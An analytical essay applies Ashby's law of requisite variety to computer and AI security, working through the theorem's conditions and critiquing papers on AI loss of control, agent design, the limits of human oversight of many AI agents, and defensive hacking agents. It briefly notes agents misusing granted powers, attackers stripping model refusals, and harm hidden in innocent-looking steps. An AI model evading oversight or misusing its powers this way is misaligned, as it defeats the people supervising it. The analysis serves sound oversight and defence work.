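# Ashby's law of requisite variety in AI security: must a defence be as varied as the attacks on it?

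## What Ashby's law says and when it holds

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping some quantity within bounds despite outside disturbances. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things. Loosely, a regulator with few responses can cancel few disturbances, and the rest affect the result. Ashby was thinking mostly of animals, whose blood and body heat have to stay within narrow limits. Writers on computer security and AI safety have since concluded from the law that a defence must be as varied as the attacks on it. The theorem supports that conclusion only under certain conditions, which people often omit when they quote it.

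In Ashby's law, "variety" means the number of distinguishable elements in a set, so a string of twelve letters made up only of a's, b's and c's has a variety of three. Ashby adds that the count depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms that can each take eight positions has 64 settings, but someone too far away to tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36. Similarly, a person who compares attacks letter by letter would count a thousand rewordings of one trick as a thousand attacks, while a person who asks only what the attacks do would count them as one.

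### A game on a table

To identify what all regulators have in common, Ashby described a game between two players, D and R, who can both see a table of letters. D first chooses a row. R, who knows which row D chose, then chooses a column, and the outcome is the letter where the row and column meet. R has a target letter, say a, and wins if it comes up.

D's move represents a disturbance, an input that could push the outcome out of the acceptable range. R is the regulator, and R's choice of column is its response. Applied to security, D is the attacker and R is the defender. The table then represents everything that determines the outcome of a given attack and response, including the system under attack.

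How well R can do depends on the table. In Ashby's smallest example, which has three rows and three columns, every row contains a, b and c, so R can force any of them. In a larger example, with five rows and four columns, R can always get a, since every row has at least one. But R can't always get b, because two rows don't have it, and can never get c, because it isn't in the table. Little can be proved about tables in general, so Ashby considered only those in which no letter occurs twice in the same column.

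Most of what follows depends on that condition. The five-row table breaks it, because one column has an a in four of its five cells. If D never plays the fifth row, R can win every time by choosing that column, without looking at D's move. Repeats like this let one response deal with several disturbances. Without them, R has to change moves whenever D does to keep the outcome the same.

Ashby used the table below to prove the theorem. The last column, which is not in his book, shows the best R can do.

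| D's move | α | β | γ | Outcome under R's best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | k, by playing γ |
| 2 | k | e | f | k, by playing α |
| 3 | m | k | a | k, by playing β |
| 4 | b | b | b | b, whatever R plays |
| 5 | c | q | c | c, by playing α or γ |
| 6 | h | h | m | h, by playing α or β |
| 7 | j | d | d | j, by playing α |
| 8 | a | p | j | j, by playing γ |
| 9 | l | n | h | h, by playing γ |

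If R ignores the target for now and tries only to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible, it can answer D's move 1 with the k in column γ. Each column contains k only once, so R has to switch columns to get k again, to α when D plays 2 and to β when D plays 3. No column has a second k for row 4, so that row must give a different letter, which can also cover at most three rows. Nine rows therefore give at least three different outcomes.

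The same count works for a table of any size. If the table has c columns and no letter repeats within a column, each letter occurs at most c times. R's plan consists of one cell from each of the r rows, and each letter can fill at most c of those cells, so the plan must contain at least r/c different letters.

This is a floor that R may not be able to reach, and on Ashby's own table R cannot reach it. Row 4 is all b's. Row 5 offers only c and q, neither of which occurs in any other row. The other seven rows need at least three letters, since no letter can cover more than three of them. R can therefore do no better than five outcomes (k, b, c, h and j), rather than the three the bound allows. The bound also limits only how many outcomes remain, not which ones. If b stands for a stolen database, R loses the database every time D plays 4, whichever column R chooses. Having enough responses by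 Ashby's count is necessary for perfect regulation under these conditions, but far from sufficient.

### Bits, entropy and channels

Ashby usually measures variety in bits, by taking the logarithm of the count to base 2. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. Division then turns into subtraction, and the floor of r/c becomes

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R),

where V(O), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. For the table above that is 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 bits, which is three outcomes again. As long as V(D) stays put, only a larger V(R) can bring the floor down, and Ashby condensed this into a slogan, "variety can destroy variety". His homely example is a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and brightness. If every negative is to come out equally sharp and equally dense, the camera needs at least twenty settings.

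Counting treats every disturbance alike, but some are more common than others. For the general case Ashby used entropy, a measure he took from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon's 1948 paper that founded information theory. If the possible states of something have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about the state before looking. Ashby's example is a British traffic light, which has four states. A motorist who arrives at a random moment finds it on red 42% of the time, on green 42%, and in each of the two changeover states 8%, so the entropy is 1.63 bits. If all four states were equally likely, it would be 2 bits, the same as counting the states gives (log₂ 4).

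Write H(X|Y) for the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known, and E for the outcome. The ban on repeats within a column now becomes a condition on uncertainty: for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, or H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). The derivation starts from an identity. The joint uncertainty about D and R is the same whichever of the two an observer learns first, so

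H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

Putting H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) can only make the right-hand side larger or leave it alone:

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).

The right-hand side is now the joint uncertainty about R and E, and a joint uncertainty never exceeds the sum of its parts, H(R) + H(E). Hence

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The middle term, H(R|D), is the part of R's variety that does not depend on the disturbance, and it raises the lower bound on H(E). If R has one fixed response to each disturbance, the term is zero and the result is H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R), the old formula written with entropies. If R picks its responses at random, regardless of the disturbance, H(R|D) equals H(R), the two cancel, and the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. However many moves a regulator has, they lower the bound only to the extent that its choice among them depends on the disturbance.

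Shannon's paper already contained a result very like Ashby's law. Suppose a line garbles some of the messages sent over it, and an engineer adds a second line to carry corrections. Shannon's Theorem 10, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem* quotes from the book edition, sets the capacity the second line needs at the uncertainty the receiver still has about the original after seeing the garbled version. A suitable code can then correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, but no code can do so if the line has less capacity. In Ashby's translation, the noise is the disturbance, the correction line is the regulator, and the message is constant because a regulator tries to keep the outcome constant. Klaus Krippendorff's dictionary entry for the theorem, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, calls it an isomorph of Ashby's law,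 meaning that the two have the same structure under different names. Ashby found his law in biology and only afterwards noticed the resemblance, as he explained in a 1958 paper on the two theorems, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (reprinted in 1991).

In practice, the law means that no regulator can remove more disturbance than it can carry information about. One of the exercises in Ashby's book applies this to an opponent. A general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute, at two bits a letter, for eight hours a day. He therefore receives at most 576,000 bits a day, while the divisions' total variety is ten million bits. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day.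 By this arithmetic he cannot achieve complete regulation, because both his intelligence and his orders carry too little information. However, the calculation does not account for walls, and a general with a fortress needs to know much less about where the divisions are.

### When one response covers many attacks

Two pages after stating the law, Ashby allowed for walls again. He had prepared for this with a puzzle about a butler who does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. The first drinks sherry or wine, the second gin or brandy, and the third red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds only whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can please whichever guest comes with just the gin and the sherry, because sherry suits two of them. In the terms of the game, the sherry column contains the outcome "contented guest" twice.

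Suppose, then, that an outcome can occur up to k times in each column. It can now occur up to kc times in the whole table, and by the same counting as before R's plan must contain at least r/(kc) different outcomes. In bits,

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log₂ k.

The entropy version changes in the same way, with a constant K subtracted from the floor. K is the variety that the arrangement absorbs without any change of response, which cyberneticians call buffering. A pinhole camera gives the photographer some buffering because it keeps near and far subjects about equally sharp, so the settings need to change only with brightness.

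Repeated outcomes can greatly reduce the number of responses a defender needs. Suppose a system faces 1,000 distinct attacks and the only acceptable outcome is that nothing bad happens. With no repeats (k = 1), the defender needs at least 1,000 responses. If a single response can produce the acceptable outcome against 100 of the attacks (k = 100), the defender needs at least ten, and ten are enough only if the sets of 100 attacks they cover do not overlap. If a single response works against all the attacks (k = 1,000), one is enough, and the defender does not need to know which attack is under way. For example, keeping a computer off the network stops all 1,000 attacks if they all come over the network.

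Regulation seldom requires the defender to hold one exact outcome, as assumed so far. Ashby defines success as keeping the outcome inside an acceptable set. In his example, a mouse that meets a cat may end up in many different postures, with one ear or two, and still have survived. If there are m acceptable outcomes, they can fill at most mkc cells of the table. Those cells have to cover r rows, so the defender needs at least r/(mk) responses. With five acceptable outcomes, the earlier minimum of 1,000 responses falls to 200, and the minimum of ten falls to two.

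Whether k or m is large depends partly on how outcomes are described. If "request refused", "request ignored" and "harmless answer given" are counted separately, there are three acceptable outcomes (m = 3). If they are all counted as "no harm", there is one acceptable outcome (m = 1), but it appears more often in each column, so k is larger. The number of responses needed is the same either way, as long as the counting is consistent. A writer who counts every rewording as a separate attack but classes outcomes only as safe or unsafe cannot assume k = 1, as the simple formula does, because many attacks are then bound to end in the same result under the same response.

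The popular version of the law assumes k = 1, usually without saying so. In this strong form, control always needs at least as much variety in the regulator as in the disturbances. Reputable sources state it too. Stuart Umpleby's dictionary entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, *Law of Requisite Variety*, gives as one of the law's two meanings that the regulator's variety must equal or exceed that of the system it regulates. A longer article on the same website, *The Law of Requisite Variety* by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, includes K in the inequality and rejects the strong form as untrue in general. They are right by Ashby's own formula. The strong form follows from the theorem when K is zero and the regulator must hold a single outcome, but it fails if either condition is relaxed.

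Their counterexample is less convincing than their algebra. They point out that a bacterium copes with a complicated world of foods and poisons using only two actions, speeding up its random movements or slowing them down. But the bacterium chooses repeatedly, and twenty choices between two actions make about a million possible sequences, so its variety over a whole search for food is not so small. The tortoise, discussed below, is a better example.

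Heylighen and Joslyn also advise always trying to maximise a system's internal variety, because the disturbances it might meet are unlimited. This seems at odds with their correction, in which one bit of buffering (K) lowers the minimum variety of outcomes by exactly as much as one extra bit of response variety. If the disturbances really have no limit, no finite set of responses can match them, and buffering must make up the difference.

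### The shell and the fencer

Ashby had drawn the contrast himself, a chapter before the theorem. In his account, a good regulator blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the things that matter, which he calls the essential variables. For example, if an air conditioner works well, a person in the room with the blinds down cannot tell whether it is hot outside. There are two extreme ways to block this flow.

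One is the tortoise's shell. It reduces all kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing at the soft tissue underneath, without the tortoise having to find out what is attacking it. Ashby puts tree bark, blubber and the human skull in the same class. At the opposite extreme is a fencer in a duel to the death, who wears no armour and survives by parrying. The fencer has to watch the opponent closely, work out what is coming, and meet an attack that may be complex and mobile with a defence that is "equally complex and mobile". If the defence succeeds, the fencer ends the duel with about as much blood as if it had never happened. The tortoise's shell achieves the same result, but the fencer needs eyes, a nervous system and years of training to do so.

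Ashby says his remaining chapters will be about active defence, and the law of requisite variety appears in one of them. The law therefore began as an answer to the question of how many parries a fencer without armour needs. Ashby adds the shell to the mathematics later, as k, but does not think it will usually be enough. He writes that the environment by itself occasionally blocks enough variety for an organism to survive, but that more commonly the regulator has to suppress the rest. He gives no count of cases to support this. It is a biologist's judgement about animals, and it may or may not carry over to software, where people design the shell and can redesign it.

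None of this makes the theorem doubtful. Ashby stressed that it does not depend on experiment and that no new device could overthrow it, because it concerns how letters can be arranged in a rectangle. He compared it to the "theorem" that four objects can form a square and three cannot. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) dismisses the law as "a limited tautology". Because the law is certain only as a statement about such rectangles, it applies to a firewall or a chatbot only so far as a rectangle of this kind describes that system.

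### What a security reading has to check

The game assumes that R knows the table, that R sees the disturbance before moving, and that no outcome repeats within a column. If the defender does not know the table or cannot see the attack in time, the floor of r/c still holds, but the defender will probably do worse than it. If outcomes repeat within a column, the floor drops, and the defender may do far better than the simple formula suggests. An argument that a defence needs more variety therefore depends on the assumption of no repeats. An argument that matching the attackers' variety will make a system safe also needs the other two assumptions.

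Whether repeats occur depends on the particular system, and has to be checked for each response by counting how many attacks on the list end acceptably if the defender makes that response and does nothing else. If the count is one for every response, the strong form of the law applies, at least where only a single outcome is acceptable. If the count is most of the attacks, one can infer very little from the length of the list about how many responses the defence needs.

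Ashby takes the table as given. He calls it the hard external world, which the regulator must put up with, though he later allows that one can usually manipulate it. Someone who runs a computer system is in an unusual position, because much of the table is the defender's own work and a software change can rewrite whole rows of it. But nobody has read all of it. An undiscovered flaw is a row whose contents the defender does not know, so R can pick the right column there only by luck. Ashby handles such ignorance by moving the uncertain part of the table, such as noise or a starting state that nobody can standardise, over to D and treating it as one more component of the disturbance. The formula then still holds, but he concedes that the regulator is no better off, because a disturbance with more components calls for a more complex plan.

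In Ashby's game, the regulator R moves after the disturbance D and with full knowledge of D's move. Ashby's mouse meets this condition when it notices the cat and gets down its hole before the cat strikes. A thermostat does not, because it responds to a cold flask only when the water has begun to cool. Ashby calls such regulators error-controlled and shows that they can never be perfect. If the response depends only on the outcome, each outcome fixes a column of the table, and since a letter occurs only once in a column, the outcome also fixes the row. There must then be as many outcomes as disturbances, so the regulator has not reduced the variety of outcomes. Ashby also argues in terms of channels that the better such a regulator holds the outcome steady, the more completely it cuts off its own source of information.

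The thermostat works because its errors vary in size. A slight cooling does no damage but is enough to switch on the heater before the water gets seriously cold. Similarly, a land animal passes through many degrees of thirst before it dies, so it has time to look for water. A defender who learns of attacks from the harm they do can regulate in the same way if a small loss comes first and gives warning of a larger one. This doesn't work against an attack whose first success is the whole disaster. Ashby's order of play also doesn't fit an attacker who can study the defence before choosing a move, because the attacker, Ashby's D, then plays second.

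## The view that a defence must be as varied as the attacks on it

The best argument for the strong form of Ashby's law comes from security, where the disturbances are caused by people who, unlike a draught, look for weaknesses. Attackers invent new attacks, and if they can study a defence first, they choose one it cannot stop.

Suppose a defender has 64 responses, each of which stops exactly one attack, and attackers know only those 64 attacks. The defender stops every attack. If the number of attacks then doubles every year while the defender's responses stay the same, after three years there are 512 attacks and the defender can stop only 64. An attacker who picked at random would fail one time in eight, but one who knows the defender's list will pick from the other 448 and succeed every time.

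Buffering delays this result but doesn't prevent it. If each response stops ten attacks (k = 10), the same defender can stop at most 640, which the attackers pass early in the fourth year. Each doubling of the number of attacks adds one bit to V(D), while a fixed k subtracts log₂ k only once, here 3.3 bits, so no fixed k can keep up with attacks whose variety grows without limit. A fixed defence can keep up only if its k grows as the attackers invent new attacks, which means that its responses must also stop attacks nobody has thought of yet. Someone who holds the strong view is assuming that such responses are rare.

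Some defences do need to be about as varied as the attacks on them. A virus scanner that compares files with a list of known malicious ones needs roughly one entry for each virus or family of near-copies. A newly written virus is not on the list, so its maintainers have to keep adding entries for as long as people keep writing viruses.

Several 2026 papers explicitly invoke Ashby's law in discussing AI. They are mostly about keeping AI systems under control or making them reliable, so their arguments apply to attackers only by extension.

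### Variety as capacity

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give four conditions for it. The person, company or state in control must be able to revise its goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, keep the goals of its parts sufficiently in line with its own, and have requisite variety. By "variety" they mean the capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.

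Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. A heater has less effective variety than intrinsic variety if its owner has set it never to run at full power. A company may own software that can cut an infected laptop off the network, but if nobody on the night shift has permission to use it, the software adds nothing to the company's effective variety at night. They hold that Ashby's law is about effective variety, which is consistent with the entropy version, since a response that the regulator never uses adds nothing to H(R).

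A response also has to come in time. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however good the heater, because it lacks what Chin and colleagues call temporal variety. They give the example of the Swiss air force, which in 2014 flew only during office hours and had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside them. Another example is a guard who passes a door every three minutes, which gives an intruder two and a half minutes to work on it unseen. AI makes such gaps more dangerous because it lets intruders work faster. Chin and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out much of the operation at request rates no human team could have reached.

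In their account, insufficient variety can make someone lose control in many ways. A firefighter's hose may not reach from the hydrant to the fire. An army may have enough guns but be unable to move them to where the enemy is. An office that can deal with any one request for information may receive a thousand at once. AI can overwhelm institutions in this last way by filling their surroundings with easily produced material. Courts, for example, face fabricated evidence that takes little effort to produce and a lot to check. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control of the things they care about without any AI system gaining control of anything.

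These are real ways to fail, but some of them are not shortages of variety in Ashby's sense. A powerful heater with only an on-off switch has a variety of two and can keep a house warm in a blizzard, while a feeble one with ten settings has a variety of ten and cannot. For the owner of the feeble heater, the blizzard is a row of the table with no warm room in it, and ten more weak settings would not put one there. The thousand requests may all be copies of the same letter, in which case the office needs more staff or a standard reply, not new kinds of reply. A defender who diagnosed a lack of variety in either case would add new kinds of response when the defence needed more power or capacity.

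Chin and colleagues also state the requirement in two ways that are not equivalent. The stronger version is that a system's effective variety must "meet the variety of the environment". The weaker version, which Ashby's table supports, is that there must be an appropriate action for any plausible state of the environment, and one action may be appropriate in many states. One of their examples shows the difference. AI has enabled people to mass-produce low-quality academic papers, and a large preprint archive responded by refusing computer science survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. The archive adopted one rule to cover all of these papers instead of matching their variety, though the rule also makes posting harder for people who write good surveys.

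They also warn that more variety can create more risk. A delivery company could give its drivers unlimited discretion, which would help them cope with closed roads but would also give them more ways to work against the company. Rules that restrain the drivers reduce their effective variety. Anyone who wants to give a defensive AI agent more powers so that it can answer more attacks faces the same trade-off, since the agent could misuse each new power or an attacker could hijack it.

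### An agent as varied as its world

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply the law to AI agents, which are language-model systems that use tools and work through thousands of steps. They complain that engineers build such agents by trial and error, and look to cybernetics for principles. In their version, the agent is the regulator and must cope with an environment such as a code base or a computer desktop.

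They state Ashby's law as a theorem: complete control requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the thing it regulates. From this they derive a principle of design. For an agent to complete tasks robustly,

min(V(outputs), V(internal states)) ≥ V(environment).

Outputs are the distinct responses and sequences of actions the agent can produce, and internal states are the distinct situations it can represent. An agent that has many tools but cannot tell apart two situations that need different ones will use the wrong tool in one of them. An agent that understands its situation but has no suitable tool cannot act on what it knows.

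The left-hand side of this inequality correctly takes the minimum, because a regulator is only as good as the narrower of its two channels. Ashby makes the same point about regulators in general, which can fail because they receive too little information, as when rain covers a driver's windscreen, or because they can do too little with it, as when a ship's rudder is stuck.

The right-hand side is the strong form. With buffering and m acceptable outcomes, Ashby's formula asks only for

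V(R) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − log₂ m,

and this reduces to the inequality of Wang and colleagues only when k and m are both one. They print the theorem without Ashby's condition that no outcome repeats within a column. They also put the variety of the whole environment where Ashby has the variety of the disturbances, although much of what varies in an environment threatens nothing. Consider an agent that checks a website for dead links. The pages may differ in millions of ways, but for each link the agent needs to distinguish only two states, working and broken, and to choose between two responses, leaving the link alone and reporting it. By the inequality it would have to be able to represent every difference between the pages.

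Wang and colleagues partly make up for this in their practical advice. They recommend that an agent normally work in a compressed version of its world that keeps only what matters for the task, and bring in the rest when the compressed version is not enough. This compression works only if the agent can safely ignore much of the environment's variety. They also point out that a few tools may be enough if the agent can combine them freely, since ten tools used in sequences of five give 100,000 possible sequences. Neither piece of advice depends on the inequality, and a security team could follow both without trying to build a monitor as complicated as everything an attacker might do.

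### One general and ten divisions

The law is more persuasive when the regulator is a person, because nobody can do much to increase a person's capacity. Ashby's general, whose ten signallers could not keep up with ten enemy divisions, would need 174 signallers to learn everything the divisions did. He still could not use what they told him, because dictating orders as varied as the divisions' manoeuvres would take 28 generals. Ashby applied the same reasoning to dictators, concluding that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to only one man-power, although people commonly called his control total.

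Someone who supervises AI agents is in a similar position. A reviewer who takes thirty seconds to approve or reject an action can make 960 decisions in an eight-hour day. If the reviewer is in charge of a hundred agents and each acts every ten seconds, the agents take 288,000 actions in that time, and the reviewer sees one in 300. The company could make the agents wait for approval, but then all hundred together could take no more than 960 actions a day.

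In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) base their scheme for governing companies' AI agents partly on this argument. They argue that the number of things a group of agents can do multiplies with each added agent and tool, while the human mind stays the same, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They add that automation makes this worse, because a company that makes it easy to launch agents will soon have many of them, and the number of pairs that may interact grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The European Union's AI Act requires people to be able to interpret, intervene in and override high-risk systems. Telukunta and colleagues think that without technical help this oversight is only nominal.

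That may well be true, but the inequality they offer for it cannot prove it. With A for the agents' behaviour and O for the oversight, they write

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O).

The right-hand side is the amount by which knowing O reduces the uncertainty about A. This amount cannot exceed H(O), so the inequality holds whatever the supervisors do. Even a supervisor who does nothing satisfies it, because H(O) is then zero, H(A|O) equals H(A), and both sides are zero. To turn the inequality into a requirement, someone would first have to decide how much uncertainty about the agents is tolerable and substitute that figure for H(A|O).

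The more basic difficulty is that the agents' total variety is the wrong thing to count. In another of Ashby's exercises, a ship's captain can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that this is normally enough for full regulation, and Ashby asks the reader to work out from that how varied the dangers to the ship can be. The answer is about 6.3 bits a second. The sea varies vastly more than that, but most of what the waves do makes no difference to the ship's safety.

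The reviewer's case changes in the same way if only dangerous actions matter. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, independently of the others. The uncertainty about whether a given action is dangerous is about 0.0015 bits, or some 424 bits for the day's 288,000 actions. The reviewer makes 960 yes-or-no decisions a day, so 424 bits is not obviously too much for one person. Rejecting any action also gives the same acceptable outcome, which is the kind of repetition that Ashby's k measures. But the reviewer has no way to find the 29 or so dangerous actions unless something reads all 288,000.

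Telukunta and colleagues want machines to do the reading. In a division of labour they credit to the trade press, machines absorb variety while people set boundaries and answer for the consequences. Software deals with routine cases, other AI systems investigate the odd ones, and people decide what remains, with the help of summaries. They write the condition for success as

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents),

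where G is the gain from all this machinery. If the varieties are counts, this is Ashby's formula with buffering for a single acceptable outcome, with G in place of k. In effect Telukunta and colleagues have given up the strong form, since with a large enough G a person of fixed capacity can supervise any number of agents.

However, the inequality does not distinguish good machinery from bad. A filter that discarded 999 of every thousand alerts at random would reduce the supervisor's load a thousandfold, but it would also hide nearly all the genuine alerts from the team. The division of labour also works only if the number of decisions that reach people stays roughly constant as the number of agents grows. Even honest agents could break this condition if each refers every case it is unsure of to a person, because twice as many agents will then refer about twice as many cases. Limits that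 people set once, such as a ban on payments above a certain sum, scale much better because they apply to any number of agents.

The evidence for the mathematical claim is thin. Telukunta and colleagues examined 62 documented failures of AI agents and found that weaknesses in human oversight contributed to 69% of them. But a human checkpoint that lacked the capacity, understanding or authority to act was the main cause of only two. They had expected oversight and interactions between agents to be the main cause of a substantial share of the failures, but 84% began with the design of a single agent. They acknowledge that their counting rule favours this result, because it assigns each failure to the earliest point at which a working safeguard would have stopped it. They did not measure the variety of any agents or supervisors, and they admit that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to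 estimate in practice and that they state their equations without deriving them. Their most direct evidence is their own experience of running agent platforms, where oversight became the bottleneck once they had automated the launching of agents, but they give no figures for this.

### The same conclusion from the price of an attack

None of these three papers addresses how many disturbances a single response can handle, although the strong form depends on the answer. Chin and colleagues come closest, because they describe Ashby's set of acceptable states and at one point require only a suitable action in each situation. Wang and colleagues quote the slogan as a theorem. Telukunta and colleagues start from the slogan and then introduce a gain that acts as a buffer, but they don't connect it to Ashby's k.

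*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues for matching the attackers on economic grounds, without citing Ashby or mentioning requisite variety. Breaking into an unfamiliar system used to take an expert weeks or months, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used crude automatic tools against thousands. Obscure systems were fairly safe because nobody could afford to attack them individually. AI agents remove this protection by making tailored attacks cheap. Even if an agent succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, its owner can expect about ten break-ins when it tries 10,000 systems.

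Zhuo and colleagues find the usual safeguards on AI models inadequate, including filtering the training data, training models to refuse, and blocking harmful outputs. An attacker who runs a model with freely available weights can strip out its refusals and need not install an output filter. Even with a filter in place, an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. They also note that an attacker needs to succeed only occasionally, while a defender who relies on filtering must catch everything, an asymmetry that resembles the strong form. They infer that defenders should build AI agents that can hack, to learn how attacks will happen before attackers carry them out.

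One can check this argument's premises against prices and success rates, but the argument is only partly about variety. A criminal who tries one well-known exploit on 10,000 neglected routers has a variety of one, and a single update would stop the attack on all of them if their owners installed it. Variety becomes important when agents adapt to systems that differ, and Zhuo and colleagues also expect agents to do this.

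Zhuo and colleagues' proposal for the hacking agents is some way from the strong form, because the defender would need to know a great many of the attacker's moves but the agents that guard real systems would not be able to make them. The hacking agents would work in sealed copies of real systems, under audit, and defenders would use their findings to write patches and tests. In terms of Ashby's table, a hacking agent finds out what is in rows the defender did not know, and a patch then changes those rows so that the defender no longer needs a separate response when the attack comes. Zhuo and colleagues would also use records of the hacking to train other agents that only detect and repair flaws, and they would release those agents without the ability to attack.

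## The view that attackers should be restricted or kept guessing

Some writers accept Ashby's law but think it is a mistake to answer attacks one at a time. A defender whose responses can't keep up with the variety of attacks can reduce that variety, or can keep changing the system so that attackers can't keep up. Adams, Hitefield and colleagues (2013) proposed doing both in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity*. The researchers, from Virginia Tech and the defence contractor L-3 Communications, looked for earlier academic work applying cybernetics to computer security and found none.

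Adams and colleagues object to a routine they call the "cyber cycle". Attackers scan a network, find a weakness and exploit it. Defenders notice, clean up, work out what happened and write a patch, and the attackers go back to scanning. Adams and colleagues draw this as two feedback loops, each feeding its output into the other. They conclude that the cycle will continue as long as defenders respond only to attacks they know about or have detected.

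### The shop kiosk

Their example is a public kiosk in a shop, where customers place online orders. In the simplest description, the kiosk is either clean or infected, so it has a variety of two. The defender's one remedy is to reboot the kiosk into a clean state at any sign of malicious activity.

This fails in two ways. Given enough time, a determined attacker could install malware that survives a reboot, even on a machine with locked-down permissions and read-only drives. The kiosk then has a state that the description left out and that rebooting doesn't fix. The defender also has to notice every infection before it harms customers, and most real systems take longer to repair than a kiosk takes to reboot. According to Adams and colleagues, when someone hacked Apple's developer sites in 2013, detection took three days and repair more than a week. They argue that nobody can know every weakness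 in a complicated system, or every trick that might work on its users, so there will always be some attack that the defender misses or can't repair in time. They call any strategy of detecting and then repairing inherently unstable.

The conclusion is believable, but the law of requisite variety does little to support it. Adams and colleagues treat the surviving malware as a shortage of variety in the regulator, and write that as a system's complexity grows without limit, the regulator's must too. Yet rebooting is a single response that removes every infection held only in the kiosk's memory. Ashby's k measures this kind of repetition. Wiping the machine and reinstalling everything from a clean copy would remove those infections and most of the malware that survives a reboot. The defender could replace rebooting with this response without gaining any variety. Ashby himself writes that the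 difficulty of regulating a system depends on the variety in the disturbances, not on the system's size, though that variety tends to rise with the number of parts.

Another of Ashby's results fits the kiosk better. A defender who waits for signs of infection is error-controlled, like the thermostat, and Ashby showed that such a regulator can never be perfect if no outcome repeats within a column. Adams and colleagues go further and take all perfect regulation to be unrealisable. Ashby gives the example of shivering, which can start when body temperature falls or when a person sees something that will bring cold, before the body has cooled. A kiosk that recognised a malicious input before running it would be like the person who shivers early. Perhaps nobody can build a detector that does this for attacks nobody has seen, but that is a claim about software and needs evidence from software.

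### Taking moves away from the attacker

Adams and colleagues' first remedy is restriction, which they call constrained variety. Firewalls, access controls and content filters keep some inputs out, so the defender needs less variety to regulate the rest.

They use one of Ashby's exercises to show how much variety a simple rule can remove. A string of ten numbers, each from 1 to 4, can take 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 forms, which is 20 bits. If neighbouring numbers may not differ by more than one, only 21,892 strings remain, or 14.4 bits. Suppose each string were a different attack and a gateway discarded every string that broke the rule. With no buffering and only one acceptable outcome, the defender would then need 21,892 responses instead of about a million, a reduction by a factor of 48.

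This does follow from the theorem, provided the defender counts the firewall's effect only once. If D includes everything attackers send, the firewall is part of the table and its effect counts as buffering (K), because blocked attacks all end in "no harm". If D includes only what gets past the firewall, V(D) is smaller and the firewall adds nothing to K. Ashby allows either boundary. Adams and colleagues invite double counting by defining disturbance as only what is allowed into the system, then crediting the regulator with constraining the "initial disturbances".

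Ashby's own advice was to look for constraints that already exist, whereas a firewall imposes a new one. He was thinking of an ecologist or economist with limited means to regulate a very large system, and wrote that a regulator whose capacity is fixed can succeed only by discovering that the disturbances are less varied than they seemed. In security, finding an existing constraint often leads to imposing a new one. A defender who finds that a thousand attacks all depend on the same network service can switch that service off.

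Adams and colleagues acknowledge that restricting attackers has limits. The extreme case is a sensitive network with no physical connection to the internet, which only authorised people may use. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, still reached such a network, and they also cite WikiLeaks as a failure of isolation. They blame "behavioral channels", which are routes through people's actions rather than through a cable. Isolation removed attacks over the network but not attacks through people. If isolation cuts a million possible attacks to ten, the defender needs far fewer responses but can still lose everything to one of the ten.

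Engineers now restrict AI agents on the same principle. For example, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes fixed rules that reject any forbidden use of a tool.

### Making the attacker do the regulating

Most computer systems change little once built, so an attacker can scan one, spend a month writing malware for it, and expect to find it unchanged. Adams and colleagues want to remove that assurance by building systems that keep changing, which they call non-stationary. A defender might replace encryption keys faster than an eavesdropper can crack one, or keep altering where and how users log in. Legitimate users must be able to follow the changes, so Adams and colleagues describe the system as encoded by a transformation U, whose inverse only those users hold.

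This reverses the roles in Ashby's game. An attacker who wants to control a machine, whatever state it is in, is trying to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. That makes the attacker the regulator and the defender's changes the disturbances.

| Part of Ashby's game | When the defender regulates | When the attacker regulates |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance (D) | an attack | the system's current configuration |
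| Response (R) | a defensive measure | an exploit |
| Target outcome | no harm | control of the machine |
| Buffering (k) | how many attacks one measure stops | how many configurations one exploit breaks |

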